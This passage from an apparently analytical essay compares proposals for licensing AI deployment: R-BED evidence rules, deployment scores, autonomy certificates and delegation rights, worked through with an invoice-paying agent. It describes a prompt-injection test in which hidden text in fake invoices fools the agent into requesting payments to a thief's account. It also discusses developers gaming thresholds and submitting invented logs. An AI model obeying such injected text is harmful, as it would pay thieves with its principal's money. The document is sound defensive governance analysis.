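2. The record states what would invalidate the permission and how monitoring would detect it.
3. Full deployment isn't allowed if the evidence refutes an important claim, or if it fails to support an absolute prohibition.
4. Nor is it allowed while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.
5. A restricted permission states its scope, scale, duration and population. If a claim about severe or irreversible harm is refuted or unresolved, the record must also name a working control, outside the model, that stops that harm from reaching people.
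6. A control counts only if there is evidence that it works.
7. For severe or irreversible harms, the building team can't be the only source of evidence, and the person who approves can't own the evaluation or the business.
8. The record gives an upper limit on the remaining risk or admits that nobody knows it. It never leaves the risk at zero by default.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a flower wholesaler wants an agent to read growers' invoices, match them to deliveries and request payments. A separate payment service should refuse to pay any bank account that isn't on its approved list. A thief could send a fake invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to pay them. The wholesaler probably couldn't recover the money, so R-BED treats the harm as high-consequence, however good the controls are.

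The wholesaler writes down two claims before testing. The first is that text in an invoice never makes the agent request a payment to an unlisted account. The second is that the payment service lets through at most 1% of such requests. The wholesaler's developers then send the agent 50 fake invoices and force 100 such requests to reach the payment service.

| Claim | First test | Status | After repairs | Status |
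|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice text never fools the agent | Fooled by 4 of 50 | Refuted | Fooled by 4 of 50 | Refuted |
| The service lets through at most 1% | 0 of 100, upper limit 3% | Unresolved | 0 of 400, upper limit 0.75% | Supported |

After the first test, rules 3 and 4 both forbid full deployment. The wholesaler suggests letting the agent handle only 5% of invoices, but rule 5 doesn't allow this, because the smaller share would mean fewer thefts but wouldn't prevent any particular one. So the agent can run only on a copy of the accounts with no real money.

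The wholesaler moves the list of accounts to a server that the agent can't edit. Its internal audit department, which has its own reporting line, repeats the tests and forces 400 requests. Fake invoices still fool the agent, so full deployment remains forbidden. But the service now counts as a working control outside the model, so a restricted permission is possible. The finance director, who had no part in the project, authorises payments of up to €2,000 to listed growers for 30 days.

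Having a clerk approve each payment wouldn't have been enough, because Srivastava counts human review as a control only after it has been tested with planted errors at a realistic workload. That kind of evidence is missing for Maven's reviewers.

To estimate the remaining risk, R-BED multiplies three quantities:

expected loss = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*) × E(*S* | *H*, *F*).

*F* is a failure, here a fooled agent, *H* is harm that gets past the controls, and *S* is the size of that harm. Fake invoices fooled the agent at an observed rate of 8%. Multiplying that rate by 0.75%, the upper limit on the chance that a failure leads to harm, and by a loss of €2,000 gives an expected loss of €1.20 per fake invoice. If the agent is fooled at the upper limit of 19%, the expected loss is still under €3.

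That average leaves out the case where a thief gets an account onto the approved list. The service would then pass every payment to that account, and 500 in one night would cost €1 million. The 400 forced requests don't test this, because all were for unlisted accounts. Srivastava requires at least one severe scenario for each high-consequence harm, which might lead a careful wholesaler to notice the gap, but a careless one could follow the rules and still miss it. Srivastava concedes that the rules "check a record, not the world", and that a complete record can describe an unsafe system.

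The wholesaler could also get round rule 3 by deciding that the first claim wasn't important. Someone independent should therefore approve the list of claims as well as the tests. The thresholds need the same scrutiny. In Srivastava's example, which is also invented, a refund agent gets a limited pilot after 60 forced attempts without a failure, against a threshold of 10%. Srivastava says a general release would need a far lower threshold.

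### How evidence lapses

Permission under R-BED can't outlast the evidence behind it. Each piece of evidence has a review date, sometimes a fixed expiry, and a list of the parts of the system it depends on. When one of those parts changes, the effect depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relies on that part.

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
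|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing permission until a deadline, but it cannot support a wider permission. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to unresolved.

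If the wholesaler switches to a new generation of the model, the result of the fake-invoice test becomes invalid, because that test depends critically on the model. The results of the forced requests need only a review, because those requests tested the payment service and depend very little on the model. Evidence about a control outside the model can therefore last much longer than evidence about the model itself. Waymo's mileage lacks this advantage because almost all of it depends critically on the driving software.

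Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a full new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after other changes. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. R-BED's rule for changes is more precise but easier to manipulate, since the applicant declares the dependencies and may also label the changes. Thirty patches could add up to a new system without triggering a retest. Srivastava acknowledges that the procedure doesn't model this and suggests that organisations set their own limit on accumulated changes.

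### Whether one good score can hide a bad one

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes something closer to an ordinary licence, a digitally signed certificate that a regulator, insurer or hospital could check automatically. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score behind it is really five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. (As defined, a more harmful system would have a higher risk value, so the scale is presumably reversed.)

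If an authority averaged the five scores, strong results could hide a serious weakness. If the wholesaler's agent scored 40 for control and 95 for everything else, its average would be 84, which passes a threshold of 80 even though nobody can reliably stop the agent. Saparning's default rule for high-risk uses prevents this by requiring every score to reach its own threshold. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach that threshold. Eide and Holt's minimum scores for the care-home robot follow the same principle.

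This answer has two gaps. Saparning allows weighted sums for "low-risk administrative deployments", which could be taken to include paying invoices, even though a mistake could send money to a thief. An average can also hide a weakness within one dimension. Suppose the control score is the average of ten tests, and the agent passes nine but fails the tenth because the stop button doesn't cancel payments already in the queue. It still scores 90 for control and passes. Saparning gives no formula for turning tests into scores, so nothing rules this out. R-BED avoids this by sorting its evidence under thirteen headings without scoring them, and by letting a single violation of an absolute prohibition block full deployment.

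Saparning would protect the evidence with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Hashes can show that a test report is the same one the authority saw, but not that the developer reported honestly, because a developer can hash an invented log as easily as a real one.

### Certificates for autonomy and irreversible actions

A certificate can also limit what an agent does without certifying that it is safe. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five rising levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent works alone but asks the user before taking consequential actions, while an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off.

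The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. An outside body would run private tests and issue the certificate. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, though minor updates could go through faster. The wholesaler's bank would know from an approver-level certificate that the agent should ask before paying, but not whether the person who answers reads the requests. Feng and colleagues themselves raise this problem of rubber-stamping.

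Their early idea for measuring autonomy has a more basic problem, because it partly measures competence when the wholesaler needs to know about restraint. Testers would run the agent alone, then add human help until it succeeds, and set its autonomy level by the help it needed. An agent that can't match invoices without a collaborator would get a low level, even if nothing stops it from sending payments unasked.

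*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes task-by-task certification for agents that act inside a person's account on someone else's platform, such as a shop or a messaging service. Permission to compare products wouldn't include permission to buy them. The standard would tighten when an agent moves from handling information to taking action, and again when the action is irreversible, financially or legally significant, or could harm third parties. The user would also have to confirm an irreversible transfer separately. Armesto and Kolb's rising threshold applies a similar requirement to each individual action.

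Under this proposal, a certificate would also stop platforms from refusing an agent just for being automated. That makes a wrongly issued certificate more dangerous, so Zhang and Xu would let platforms suspend an agent on documented evidence, or briefly in an emergency.

### Objections to licensing

Licensing costs money and takes time. If an audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million but 20% for one that earns $5 million. Illinois exempts smaller developers from the audit, but a small company's agent can also empty a bank account. Scaling the requirements to the possible harm makes more sense, and all the academic schemes except the autonomy certificates explicitly do this. Delay is harder to avoid. MultiState notes that auditors have only about a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois will require, and a shortage of qualified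 auditors would create queues. R-BED's restricted permission helps by letting a company start with limited use while it collects the rest of the evidence.

Large firms may also use licensing to their advantage. Saparning expects certification to create a "strategic moat", with network effects, regulatory lock-in and economic rents, and seems to regard this as a strength. The paper's example is Boeing, which it says controls certification workflows with the American aviation regulator. This example is better evidence for the objection than for the scheme, because the regulator had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

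Zhang and Xu compare three possible certifiers. A platform knows its own systems best but may use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. A government agency has less reason to favour a company but may be slow and lack technical detail. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public oversight, with published standards, appeals and limits on conflicts of interest, at least where a platform competes with the agents it would judge.

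In Illinois, the developer will hire its own independent auditor, which Carahsoft says cannot have a financial interest in the developer. That presumably rules out owning shares, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Such an auditor might not meet Srivastava's definition of I3. Publishing the findings makes leniency riskier, and Illinois requires a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Zhang and Xu would also make certifiers liable for grossly negligent reviews. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

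The remaining objection is that companies can game a threshold. A payment service that lets through 1% of bad requests has about a 2% chance of blocking 400 in a row. If the wholesaler can run the series 20 times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 30%. Setting the threshold in advance doesn't prevent this, so the wholesaler must report every attempt, as with backtests. In response to the objection, Saparning proposes using several dimensions, tying each score to evidence, and letting regulators raise thresholds when they detect gaming. The first two make cheating harder. Raising a threshold helps only if the test still measures the right thing, because a developer that has trained its agent on the test questions can probably pass at 95 as well as at 90. Private tests like those Feng and colleagues propose are a better defence, as long as the assessor keeps replacing them.

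None of the four papers reports a trial showing that its scheme improves decisions. Zhang and Xu's evidence is a simulation with chosen values. In its shopping example, nearly all the benefit comes from greater investment in agents, worth $3.73 billion a year, with only $0.05 billion from lower risk. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses to test, including that the rules block decisions experts consider unsupported without blocking many good ones, and says nobody has run the studies. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same application files, some with planted faults, have only one group use R-BED, and count the faulty systems each group approves and the sound ones it rejects.
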